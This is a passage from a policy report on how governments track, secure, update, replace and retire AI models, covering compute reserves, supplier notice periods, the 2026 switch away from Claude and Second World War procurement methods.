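| Test date | March 3, with a new test due after any change of version | No, only whether testing took place, and only for high-impact uses |
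| Retirement date | End of supplier's support, or contract end if earlier | No, only that a use has already been retired |

Each entry has to name the developer as well as the seller. Otherwise, an agency that bought a platform from Palantir might record only Palantir and miss the entry when it searches for Claude. The retirement date matters most to the agency's budget staff, who need to know a year ahead that a replacement will cost money.

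Staff will forget to record some systems, so the agency should compare the register every month with its bills and its access logs.

| In the register | On a bill | In the access logs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | An office bought a service and told nobody |
| No | No | Yes | Staff are using free accounts, or other software has acquired an AI feature |
| Yes | Yes | No | Nobody uses the service, or its traffic bypasses the gateway |
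| Yes | No | Yes | The state hosts the model, or a contractor pays the bill |

Suppose the large agency in the earlier hosting example receives a bill for 208 billion tokens in one month, but its gateway counted only 180 billion. At that example's average price, the 28 billion uncounted tokens cost about $200,000. The agency first subtracts any undisplayed tokens the supplier has itemised. It then groups the rest by access key, the code that identifies which account sent a request. If one key belongs to a pilot that supposedly ended in spring, somebody is still running it without tests or an owner.

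The same comparison can also reveal waste. If 3,000 of an agency's 10,000 subscribers haven't logged in for three months, the agency is spending $720,000 a year on their subscriptions at $20 a month each. But it should ask them before cancelling, because some may need the tool only in an emergency.

Reconciliation will miss an AI feature that comes free inside another product and runs entirely on the vendor's machines, because there is no separate bill and the traffic looks normal. One such feature, a building-maintenance chatbot, surprised GSA. Contracts should require software suppliers to report new AI features before switching them on.

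### Custody of weights

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so a stocktake won't reveal the loss. Protecting the weights therefore depends on restricting who can read the files. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
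| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading cyber powers in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable cyber powers, making the theft a top priority |

An agency that downloads Apertus, the Swiss public model, doesn't need to worry about theft because anyone can have a copy. It still has to guard against tampering, which it can detect by checking the file's hash. An unreleased frontier model on a classified network is a target for foreign intelligence services, so it needs level 4 or 5 on RAND's security scale. RAND doubted that companies could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies.

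Much of the protection comes from keeping few copies of the model, requiring two people to approve access, and limiting the bandwidth of connections to the machines. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each fills a terabyte. Sending that file out over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days. The same connection could carry about 300,000 tokens of answers per second, far more than the agency in the hosting example needs. A limit on outgoing data therefore hampers theft without slowing the staff, provided somebody is watching the traffic.

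IFP, an innovation policy think tank, recommends that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and government-funded research centres agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. A prototype would show what the precautions cost and how much they inconvenience users. It might also reassure developers who hesitate to let the state hold their weights. But success at one well-staffed facility would be weak evidence that dozens of ordinary agencies could protect weights equally well.

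### Escrow and yearly certification

Companies that depend on a small software supplier sometimes have it deposit its source code with a neutral agent, who releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. A government could make a similar arrangement for a frontier model, with the agent holding the weights, the software needed to run them and the setup instructions. The agent should also periodically start the model and run a set of test questions, because otherwise nobody may discover that the deposit is incomplete and unusable until the government needs it.

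The main difficulty with escrow is agreeing on what triggers release of the model weights. Bankruptcy is easy to define, but a supplier that withdraws because it objects to a military use is a harder case, because releasing the weights would remove the limit it was trying to enforce. Many developers would refuse to sign a clause that allowed this. It would be easier to agree that the government may continue the uses both sides had already accepted, for a fixed period, while it finds a replacement. Escrow also secures only the deposited version, so the contract needs to require a new deposit for each major version.

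Trump's memorandum requires defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must terminate contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum doesn't mention escrow. Running a model on the state's own machines would meet the requirement more directly than escrow. A contract clause alone would be the weakest protection, because a court can award damages for a breach but can't quickly restore a service.

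A government could also require a named official to certify each stored model every year. The United States has a similar practice for its nuclear weapons. It has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992, and relies instead on inspections, experiments and computer simulations. Every year the directors of its weapons laboratories assess whether the stockpile is still safe and reliable. The official responsible for a model would confirm that its hash matches the one on record, the access log has no gaps, the licence is valid, and the model still passes its tests.

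Stored models differ from warheads in why they stop working. A warhead's materials deteriorate, while a weights file can stay identical for decades but become unusable because the hardware and software around it have changed. A model stored in 2026 may not run on the systems the agency owns in 2029, so the yearly check has to include starting the model from its backup copy on current machines.

### Reserving computers for an emergency

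Plans to reserve computing capacity are older than the present demand for chatbots. In 2020 a consortium pooled supercomputers for research on covid-19. The White House's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Blueprint* (2021) proposed making such an arrangement permanent, so that the government could call on computers and experts from several sectors in a national crisis. OODA Loop reports that the blueprint compared the reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines commit aircraft for military use in emergencies. A pilot office followed, and its aims include approving access in advance, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes an exercise in August 2024 in which officials rehearsed two imaginary crises. Such an exercise can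 expose confusion about who makes decisions, but it can't show how long it takes to move real work onto borrowed computers.

More recent proposals concern frontier models directly, and they disagree about whether the state should own the reserve. In a letter to congressional leaders in May 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators under government control (Lehane, 2026). He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of oil. His main argument was that models improve within months but new computing capacity takes much longer, so a government that waits for a better model before ordering machines will get them too late. This argument is sound, although the company would benefit from the policy because a government with more machines can run more of OpenAI's models.

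Major Katherine Carroll, a Space Force fellow at CSET, argues against stockpiling chips. In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), reprinted by QOSHE, she says they would sit idle between crises, the government would compete with commercial buyers for scarce supplies, and the stockpile might still be too small for a war with China. She proposes giving the military the right to run classified work in commercial data centres during defined emergencies, with software separating it from other customers' work. Current rules require such work to be done in dedicated facilities under government control, partly because foreign nationals may work in commercial ones. Carroll accepts that software controls can fail but thinks the risk may be worth taking if it lets the military retrain a critical model in days instead of weeks.

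In August the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a technology and security think tank, promoted a similar Strategic Compute Reserve. Under its plan, the Pentagon would negotiate access to commercial data centres and certify their security in peacetime. This is better than relaxing the rules after a war has started, when nobody would have time to inspect the buildings. The think tank reports that the military's use of its Maven system rose by 4,425 percent during a 2026 campaign, to a peak of 20 billion tokens a day. If that percentage compares the peak with the level before the campaign, use started at about 440 million tokens a day.

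At the cautious efficiency assumed in the earlier hosting example, about sixty servers with 480 accelerators in total could process twenty billion tokens in a day. Busy hours or larger models could require several times as many. Even so, a large commercial data centre has far more, which suggests that the shortage is of machines cleared for secret work and connected to the right network. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) likewise identifies shortages of classified computing as a cause of delayed or abandoned projects. Certifying more machines in advance may therefore help more than buying chips without secure facilities to house them.

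Trump's memorandum leaves room for both approaches. It called for a plan within 90 days to give national security agencies adequate computing power, including new high-security facilities if Congress provides the money. The state could sensibly own enough capacity to keep essential services running in the first weeks of a crisis, and hold rights to call up private capacity for the rest. The government would have to pay data-centre owners for those rights and practise using them. It would also have to decide in advance which commercial customers would lose capacity, because hospitals and banks may need it in the same crisis.

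### When to order more accelerators

For the steady growth of ordinary work, an agency can calculate when to place its next order. Accelerators aren't used up, but one that is busy with appeals can't do anything else, so spare capacity shrinks as demand grows. If growth averages *g* accelerators a month, varies from month to month with a standard deviation of *σ*, and an order takes *L* months to arrive, the agency should order when its spare capacity falls to

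*gL* + *zσ*√*L*

The first term is the growth expected before delivery. The second is a safety margin, where *z* depends on how sure the agency wants to be that it won't run out. For 95 percent certainty, *z* is about 1.645 if growth roughly follows a bell curve.

For example, if an agency's demand grows by an average of 40 accelerators a month, with a standard deviation of 20, and delivery takes nine months, expected growth during the wait is 40 × 9, or 360. The safety margin is 1.645 × 20 × 3, or about 99. The agency should order when it has about 459 spare accelerators. It has to count machines already on order as spare, or it will repeat the order every month until they arrive.

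The square root assumes that months of unexpectedly high and low demand partly cancel out, which may not happen here. If a popular new agent raises demand in one month, it will probably raise it in the next month too. In the extreme case where every month's surprise is the same, the margin grows with *L* instead of √*L*.

| Change to the inputs | Spare accelerators that trigger an order |
|---|---|
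| None | 459 |
| Certainty raised to 99 percent | 500 |
| Wait cut to four and a half months | 250 |
| Wait averages nine months with a standard deviation of two | 525 |
| Every month's surprise is the same | 656 |

A shorter wait for delivery makes the biggest difference, so an agency might gain more from a framework contract with guaranteed delivery than from a better demand forecast. Such guarantees will be expensive for now. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank, reported in May that chip manufacturing was beginning to limit the expansion of AI computing.

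If the agency orders 360 accelerators at a time, it will have about 280 spare on average. At $500,000 for a server with eight accelerators, the spares are worth $17.5 million and lose about $4.4 million in value a year over a four-year life. The agency can recover some of this cost by using them for work that can stop at short notice, such as testing new models.

The same formula works for a budget. If an agency spends $1.5 million a month on tokens, with a standard deviation of $300,000, and needs four months to get more money approved, it should request more when about $7 million is left. The formula doesn't suit emergencies like the surge in Maven use, which past monthly growth could not have predicted. To set emergency reserves and wartime allotments, officials need to decide separately which crisis to prepare for.

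### Why a stored model loses value

Oil in a petroleum reserve will still be useful in ten years because the engines that burn it will have changed little, but a stored model has newer competitors almost at once. IFP cites evidence that the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months, and METR's figures for models since 2024 suggest a faster pace. Even at the slower rate, a model stored for 21 months can complete tasks only an eighth as long as the newest model can.

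How much usefulness an old model loses depends on the job. It summarises a typed appeal as well as it did when the agency tested it, so if it met the standard then, it may be a good fallback for years. In cyber defence, the standard keeps rising because attackers get better models. An agency should therefore judge each stored model by the task it is meant to take over, and replace it when it can no longer pass the current test for that task. A few old models are worth keeping for routine work, but a large collection would be of little use.

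The strongest reason to put most of a reserve's budget into computers is that they lose value more slowly than models and can run whichever model is best when an emergency comes. But computers are useless without a model that the agency has tested and may legally run, so the agency also needs a stock of substitute models. A model counts as a substitute for a task only if it has passed the acceptance test for that task, has security approval on the right network, and is connected to the agency's gateway. Two products built on the same developer's model should count as one substitute, because a ban or withdrawal would affect both.

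Keeping a substitute ready is fairly cheap. The benefits office's test of 3,000 appeals cost about $90,000. Repeating it every four months would cost $270,000 a year, or 1.5 percent of the $18 million rental bill in the hosting example. An agency with fifty tasks would pay far more, and would have to choose the tasks that must not be interrupted.

Agencies could spread the cost by sharing models and their records. Trump's memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models that agencies can reach from separate secure networks. Model files alone would save each agency little work. If every model came with its test records, known refusals and security documents, a second agency could limit most of its testing to what is specific to its own tasks. Those records would need to be maintained as carefully as the models, because Brookings warns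 that a pilot started today may be obsolete before an agency can expand it, and the pilot's test results would be equally out of date.

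## Updating, replacing and retiring models

The benefits office can lose its summariser even if it keeps perfect records of it, because the supplier decides how long to run the model. The supplier maintains the weights and usually the servers. The office has to keep its own application working with whatever the supplier provides, and confirm after each change that the summaries are still good enough.

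| Change | Who makes it | What the agency should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch to the server software | Supplier or cloud company | A short set of fixed questions |
| New filter settings | Supplier | Tests for refusals of permitted work |
| New standing instructions | Agency or its contractor | The acceptance test for the affected task |
| New tool, such as access to payment records | Agency or its contractor | Attack tests and the security authorization |
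| New model version | Supplier | The whole acceptance test, and at least a review of the authorization |

Staff also need training when a model is replaced. Caseworkers who know that the old model does poorly on handwritten appeals will check those carefully, but the new model may make mistakes on other kinds of cases. Half an hour of training for 10,000 staff costs $300,000 at $60 an hour, more than three times the cost of the benefits office's acceptance test.

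### Automatic updates and pinned versions

Automatic updates bring fixes and better models without any work by the agency, but they can also change the system's behaviour without anyone noticing. news.baeke.info (2026), summarising Microsoft's guidance, warns that a replacement can write longer and more hedged summaries, leave out fields that other software reads, or use its tools in a different order, while the error rate stays flat. If the office's case system expects a list of grounds of appeal and the new model omits it, the case system may file an empty list.

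Microsoft can upgrade a commercial cloud customer before the new version is separately available in that customer's region, so the customer may be unable to test it there first. In Azure Government, its cloud for US public bodies, Microsoft upgrades standard services automatically if a matching replacement exists. On March 31, 2026, it retired an early version of GPT-4o and moved standard-service customers to GPT-4.1. Customers with reserved capacity must switch models themselves, or their service stops.

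Pinning a model version avoids unexpected changes but keeps the model's known faults. Microsoft can patch the software around a pinned model without affecting its answers, so pinning needn't leave the server insecure. If somebody discovers wording that hijacks the model, the agency can try to filter out that wording and take away some of the model's tools, but removing the weakness from the weights takes further training, which usually means a new version. The agency can keep a pinned version only until the supplier retires it.

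The best policy for most agencies is to pin the model version and set a date for replacing it. The agency can try the new version on a small share of requests and keep the old one available in case it needs to switch back. Urgent security fixes need a faster route. Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* allows security updates outside the normal release cycle. An agency could do the same for models by installing the fix, limiting the model's permissions and running the full test afterwards.

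### How much notice suppliers give

The main suppliers publish their minimum notice periods, in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, AWS's *Model lifecycle* and similar pages by OpenAI and Microsoft.

| Service | Minimum notice before retirement | What happens on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months, or three for specialised variants and image models; previews may get only two weeks | Requests fail |
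| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail |
| Amazon Bedrock, for models launched since September 7, 2026 | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail, and customers must move themselves |
| Azure Government | 60 days, with a second warning at 30 | Standard services move to a matching replacement, if there is one |

An agency shouldn't rely on these pages alone, because the suppliers can rewrite them. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months' notice. Every retirement it has announced since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. OpenAI makes an exception to its notice periods for safety or compliance concerns. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down only three months later, on January 14, 2027, and it published no reason alongside the dates. One customer complained on OpenAI's community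 forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". The agency's contract should therefore fix the notice period and define any safety exception narrowly.

Retirement dates also depend on who hosts the model. Microsoft's published schedule as of May 2026 keeps GPT-4.1 in Azure Government until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI shuts it down on its own service. Anthropic likewise lets Amazon and Google set the dates for Claude on their clouds.

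An agency can often start preparing to replace a model before the formal retirement notice arrives. Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at commercial launch, normally 18 months ahead. Anthropic publishes a date before which it doesn't expect to retire each model, typically a year after launch. The agency can enter these dates in its register on the day it starts using the model.

### The Pentagon's 30-day target

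The Pentagon worries as much about getting new models late as about losing old ones. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, it aims to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, a goal it calls "AI model parity", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that meeting this target is to be a "primary procurement criterion" and contrasts it with the 18 months Microsoft took to bring GPT-4 to its top-secret cloud.

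Models on Azure Government still seem to lag behind those available to commercial customers. The newest OpenAI chat model on Microsoft's May schedule was GPT-5.1, in a version dated November 2025. By June, OpenAI's *Deprecations* was directing commercial customers to GPT-5.5. This is only one cloud, and the Pentagon may receive some models sooner through other channels.

Security approval is a large part of the delay. According to a working group's guide quoted by FedTech (2025), a first authorization to operate takes six months to three years, and the delay sometimes adds more than $1.5 million to a system's operating costs. The Pentagon can't meet a 30-day target if it repeats that process for every model. One remedy is for an office to accept an authorization that another office has granted. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports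 that Hegseth wants the department's AI office to speed this up.

Continuous authorization is another remedy. In an ordinary authorization, an official approves a system as it stands, so a big change can require a fresh decision. With continuous authorization, the official approves how a team builds, tests, releases and monitors its software, and the team can then release changes that pass the agreed checks without asking again. The U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) sets four prerequisites: an existing authorization, certified tools for building and running software, controlled releases, and constant monitoring with alerts and an active defence against attackers.

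Continuous authorization suits an agency's own application better than a supplier's model. The agency can automatically test each new version of the supplier's model and block any that fails, but it can't inspect the training that produced it. Continuous authorization also covers only security. A model that resists every attack may still leave out grounds of appeal, so the agency still needs the acceptance test.

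### The September 2026 software procedures

The US Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, requires the office responsible for each AI-enabled capability to identify the risks, set measurable performance benchmarks and check that the system meets them before deployment. The office must then keep monitoring the benchmarks while the system is in use. Authorizing officials are to accept standard evidence from other offices instead of repeating the same assessments. Even with automated tests, teams still need periodic government tests of their cyber defences.

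The instruction also requires an automated inventory of commercial software and subscriptions, with versions, usage, costs and the dates when support ends. An office that keeps such an inventory should know in advance when a model will be retired. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record which models and versions they used, and train the appropriate staff in the risks. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers remain accountable for AI-generated code, and that a human must approve changes to critical security or safety functions.

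Much of the section on AI concerns coding tools, so parts of it don't fit a chat service well. For example, the duty to record versions covers models that generate or test software, so a military office that uses a model only to summarise documents might conclude that the duty doesn't apply. The monitoring duty is broader and probably more useful, if offices choose demanding benchmarks.

### A calendar with a 90-day gap

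Suppose the supplier gives the benefits office 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The office needs 30 days to test a replacement, 90 to get it authorized and 30 to change over, which includes reconnecting records and training staff. Completing these steps in sequence takes 150 days. The old model stops on day 60, when the authorization is a third complete, and the office has no approved model in use until day 150.

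In general, if testing takes *T* days, authorization *A*, changeover *C* and the notice is *N*, the gap is

*T* + *A* + *C* − *N* = 30 + 90 + 30 − 60 = 90 days

If the supplier retires a model every year, the office spends three months of each year without one. An automatic upgrade would keep the service running during those months, but on a model the office hasn't approved.

The office needs to know what the gap costs before deciding how much to pay to close it. Suppose the summaries save half an hour on each of 500 appeals every working day. At $60 an hour, losing them costs $15,000 a working day. A 90-day gap contains about 64 working days, so it costs about $960,000.

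| Plan | Days from notice to an approved model | Days without one | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in sequence, 60 days' notice | 150 | 90 | None, but $960,000 of staff time lost |
| Testing and authorization together, 60 days' notice | 120 | 60 | About $100,000 on average |
| Everything in sequence, 150 days' notice | 150 | 0 | About $140,000, if the supplier charges its costs |
| Standby supplier, already tested and authorized | 30 | 0 | About $570,000 a year |

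If the office tests and authorizes a replacement model in parallel, it risks authorizing a model that then fails its test. If authorization costs $500,000 and one replacement in five fails, the office wastes $100,000 per replacement on average but saves 30 days, worth about $320,000. Authorization alone still takes 30 days longer than the notice period, so parallel work isn't enough to finish the replacement in time. If continuous authorization cut approval to 30 days, the office could test and approve the model in the first month and change over in the second, finishing on day 60, the last day of the notice period.

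Longer notice costs little at this scale. At the prices in the earlier hosting example, keeping four servers running for an extra 90 days costs about $140,000, and other customers might share them. The supplier may charge more than that. AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle* tells customers to expect higher prices during "extended access", a late stage in retiring some older models, and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. The office would also keep the old model's faults for longer. Even at several times the supplier's costs, though, the extension could cost the office less than a 90-day gap.

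Of these plans, only a standby supplier helps if the model disappears without warning. Repeating the benefits office's test every four months costs $270,000 a year, and the total above includes another $300,000 a year to keep the standby's authorization current after the initial approval. The arrangement pays for itself if it prevents a 90-day gap at least once every 20 months. With no notice, the office would still lose 30 days to the changeover unless it had rehearsed the move. It could rehearse by sending 5 percent of its appeals to the standby all year, so that the connections work and some caseworkers know the product. Regular use also helps on Bedrock, where customers may lose access to a retiring model after 15 days of inactivity.

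In Azure Government, Microsoft makes a replacement available for testing only about 30 days before the old model retires. An office that waited for it and then completed every step in sequence would have a gap of 120 days. The office could start testing about 60 days sooner in the commercial cloud, but it might have to use invented appeals because real ones contain personal data. Sometimes the replacement is available earlier. GPT-4.1 was already running in Azure Government when Microsoft listed it as the replacement for a later version of GPT-4o.

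The simplest solution is to use the published retirement dates and start the replacement process at least 150 days before the earliest date. The office may then replace a model somewhat sooner than it had to. It still can't adopt every release if a new version appears every four months and approval takes five. It would fall further behind each time it tried to adopt the latest version, so it should skip some versions deliberately.

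### How agencies replaced Claude

Accounts differed on how quickly agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products under Trump's order of February 27, 2026. PBS reported that most agencies had to stop at once and that the Pentagon had six months. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reported that the six months also applied to other agencies that used them.

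Many civilian agencies acted within days. By Monday, March 2, the State Department had announced that its internal chatbot, StateChat, would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now". Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, which summarizes a Nextgov report, says the chatbot had been using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that the change moved its training data cutoff back from June 2025 to May 2024. Staff who had built their own tools on Claude had until March 6 to switch.

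The same Monday, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency said his agency and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were ending all use of Anthropic's products. The Treasury, NASA, the Office of Personnel Management and the International Trade Administration told FedScoop they had stopped using Claude or planned to. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff only in December, under the $1 offer. GSA cancelled that offer and removed Anthropic from USAi and the Multiple Award Schedule, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*.

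These are mostly announcements, and they don't establish when the last office stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had a harder job because Claude was already embedded in military platforms. It's unclear how much the Pentagon had replaced when its six-month period ended on August 27. The California court suspended the government-wide order after 27 days, but several agencies had acted on it by then. An agency that is allowed to buy Claude again would still need to restore its connections and authorization, and its staff would have to get used to it again.

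The department can't have put StateChat's substitute model through a 150-day process over a weekend. It presumably had access to GPT-4.1 already, and accepted a model with older training data to keep the service running. Neither GPT-4.1 nor Sonnet 4.5, the model it replaced, was a long-term solution. Anthropic was due to retire Sonnet 4.5 from its own service on November 30, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 in January. The department may have longer if another company hosts StateChat's model, but even without the ban it would have had to plan a replacement within about a year.

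### When a developer withdraws its own model

Developers also withdraw models for their own reasons, and the effect on an agency depends on how it gets access. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models from ChatGPT on February 13 but keep them available to customers who connected their own applications. An agency whose staff used ChatGPT directly had 15 days to adjust, while one that had built its own chat service on the same models could keep using them. OpenAI also let business and enterprise customers keep GPT-4o until April 3 in custom chatbots they had already set up.

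OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, when it released GPT-5, and restored it after some subscribers said they needed more time. Customers can therefore sometimes get more time with a model, but an agency can't count on this when it schedules a replacement.

When a developer retires a specialised model, a government team that uses it may have no obvious replacement. On November 5, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5.5 Cyber, a preview model for cybersecurity work, on February 1. It recommends switching to "the most capable cyber model available to you", which depends on what OpenAI has cleared each customer to use. A team that defends government networks with GPT-5.5 Cyber would need to arrange access to a replacement before February. OpenAI gave 88 days' notice, far more than its policy guarantees for preview models.

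When a developer pauses the training of a new model or shelves one before release, government services keep running, but an agency that had planned to move to the new model may lose its replacement while the old model's retirement date stays the same. Suspending a model already in use interrupts customers immediately. OpenAI's safety exception allows for this, and its June policy promised only as much notice as "reasonably possible" in such cases. The agency can reduce both risks by requiring the supplier to keep the old version running until the agency has accepted a new one, except where running it would be dangerous, and by keeping its standby on another developer's model.

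### Leaving a supplier

When an agency leaves a supplier, it has to recover its data before the supplier deletes it. The Pentagon's September instruction says subscription contracts should provide for export in non-proprietary formats, help with the exit, and the timely return and destruction of data. Because the instruction says "should", a contract could omit these terms. Whatever the terms, the agency ought to load the export into another system while its old accounts still work, and check that it can find a few hundred known conversations with their attachments and dates.

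Deletion comes after that check. GSA's clause lets the contracting officer postpone it, so the officer needs to know in time about any lawsuit or investigation that requires a delay. The supplier should certify in writing which systems it has cleared, including its subcontractors' systems, and when any remaining backups will expire. The agency can't search the supplier's machines to confirm this, but an auditor with access to storage records could check a sample. Deleting the files wouldn't undo any training the supplier had already done with them, so the agency depends on the contract's ban on such training.

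Agencies must keep some records after they retire a system. When Health and Human Services dropped Claude, it planned to preserve users' history, according to an internal email obtained by FedScoop. The September instruction requires military offices to manage records after software is retired, for as long as the approved schedules require. The benefits office may need more than a conversation log. If a tribunal asks in 2029 why a summary left out a ground of appeal, the office won't be able to run the retired model again. It needs the original appeal, the standing instructions, the summary, the model version and the caseworker's corrections. Anthropic has committed to preserving its old weights and hopes to make past models available again, but it has set no date for doing so.

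To prove that access has ended, the agency should cancel every account and access key, then send a request with each old key and record that it fails. It can use usage records to find forgotten keys beforehand. Anthropic, for example, lets customers download their usage by key and model. The agency should then check that a month of gateway logs shows no traffic to the old service. These checks cover only the agency's own accounts, and contractors may still reach the model through theirs. After the ban on Claude, Taft expected that the government might ask contractors to certify that they weren't using it.

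If the agency hosted the model itself, it has to give the supplier proof of deletion. It must find and erase every copy of the weights, including those on test servers and in backups, and record who erased them. If a backup were missing from the register, the agency would still have a model it no longer has the right to run, and a thief could still copy it.

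## Buying in wartime and under emergency powers

A supplier can normally retire a model or turn down a contract, and the agency has to plan around that decision. In a war or other emergency, the US government can order a company to serve it first, and perhaps to accept work the company doesn't want. It used such powers most extensively during the Second World War. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use them against Anthropic.

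In this section, "wartime buying" means purchases by a government that has turned much of its country's economy over to a war. A country can fight without doing this. For example, the Pentagon was involved in a military conflict in 2026 and still bought its AI through ordinary contracts and other transaction agreements.

| | Civilian | Peacetime defence | Wartime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Good service at a reasonable cost | Military advantage over many years | The most output by a given date |
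| Competition | Open, or among firms in a catalogue | Often among a few firms, sometimes only for the prototype | Little, because officials negotiate with firms that can start at once |
| Price | Usually fixed or metered | Fixed for known products, costs reimbursed for uncertain ones | Costs plus a fee, and the state may recover excess profits later |
| Who bears the risk | Mostly the supplier, once it has agreed a price | Both | Mostly the state, which may also build the factory |
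| Secrecy | Low | Mixed | High, sometimes even towards the workers |
| Compulsion | Almost none | Priority over other customers' orders | Forced contracts, rationing and bans on civilian production |
| Review | Auditors, courts and losing bidders | The same, with less access to classified work | Mostly after the event |

### The War Production Board

President Franklin Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, and put Donald Nelson, an executive at the retailer Sears, in charge. According to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, the Board could allocate materials and factories, compel any producer to accept a war order and requisition property. It seldom had to compel anyone, because companies knew it could and needed the raw materials it controlled.

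One of Nelson's first orders ended car production, and the last car left the line on February 10. Car makers then made more than half of the country's aircraft engines and 80 percent of its tanks and tank parts. In March Nelson told officials to negotiate contracts instead of holding competitions, which saved a lot of time. About 100 large companies received most of the work. Many small firms went bankrupt because they couldn't get materials.

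Nelson left purchasing to the Army and the Navy, which ordered more than the economy could make. Gropman cites new factories that had no prospect of getting the raw materials for their planned output. Locomotive plants switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more.

### Cost-plus contracts and government-owned plants

The usual wartime contract paid the company's costs plus a fixed fee. The law capped the fee at 7 percent, most companies got 5, and the Army Air Forces usually paid 4.

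Suppose the Pentagon asks a developer to build a model for a disconnected network. The developer expects to spend $400 million and agrees to a fixed fee of $20 million, or 5 percent of that estimate. If the work costs $600 million, the government pays $620 million. Under a fixed price of $420 million, the developer would have lost $180 million. Because of that risk, it would probably have refused the job or asked for far more. Cost-plus contracts suit urgent work that nobody has done before, because neither side can estimate the cost.

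The fee in our example stays at $20 million however much the developer spends, so Gropman is only partly right that such contracts tied profits directly to costs. The developer still gains from a high first estimate and has little reason to economise afterwards. In 1942 Congress also let the government renegotiate war contracts and recover excessive profits.

The government often built the factory as well and hired a company to run it. Ford ran the Willow Run bomber plant, which belonged to a federal corporation, and Chrysler ran the Army's tank arsenal near Detroit. A company that built a tank factory with its own money risked having no customers after the war. Ownership also let the government choose who would get the plants after the war. Alcoa had been the only American producer of new aluminium before the war and ran many of the government's aluminium plants during it. Afterwards the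 government sold plants to Reynolds and Kaiser, which gave Alcoa two competitors.

The same arrangement would work for a data centre that the state owns and a cloud company operates. The state could replace an operator that performed badly and keep the machines. But it would have less to sell at the end, because accelerators lose most of their value within a few years.

### The Manhattan Project's contracts

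The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used cost-plus contracts, and the government owned the plants and what they produced. Du Pont designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The company had been reluctant to take the job. It did not want a reputation for profiting from weapons, and it insisted that the government bear liability for accidents. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos. When Du Pont left in 1946, General Electric took over Hanford.

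Secrecy removed most of the usual review of the Manhattan Project. Few workers knew what they were making, only a handful of members of Congress knew what the money was for, and Senator Harry Truman's committee on war contracts agreed not to investigate. This let Leslie Groves, the general in charge, move very fast, but hardly anyone outside the project could have noticed waste.

Even this project had to wait for materials. Its orders initially had a priority rating of AA-3, well below the top. Groves obtained the power to use the highest rating, AAA, for urgent items only after he threatened to blame Nelson if the project failed. Copper was so scarce that the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets.

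### When too many orders held the top rating

Wartime officials directed scarce materials in two ways, according to a document in the U.S. Congressional Serial Set. A preference rating set the order in which users got a material, while an allocation assigned a quantity of it to a particular purpose.

The government began by rating orders. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes a scale of three letters, each with ten numbered bands. Factories had to finish A-1 work before A-2 work. Officials gave out A-1 freely because they couldn't be blamed if a top-rated order arrived late. Main contractors could also rate their orders to subcontractors, and they too chose A-1. The rating soon became no more than a "hunting license" for materials. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten bands, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later it added higher ones.

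New bands couldn't solve the problem, because a rating ranks orders without limiting how many there are. If top-rated orders add up to more steel than the mills can make, some will go unfilled, and which ones depends on who ordered first or argued hardest. Officials can add a higher rating, but they have the same reasons as before to grant it.

A second scheme, the Production Requirements Plan, had the Board examine each manufacturer's contracts and stocks and decide how much material the manufacturer could buy, but the Board had too few staff to do this. Today's US system for priority orders avoids some of the inflation in ratings by having only two, DO and DX. Only the defence secretary or the deputy secretary can give a Pentagon programme the higher rating, DX.

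### The Controlled Materials Plan

In November 1942 the Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Nearly every weapon needed at least one of these metals, so by controlling them the Board could hold the whole programme to a feasible size. It worked as follows:

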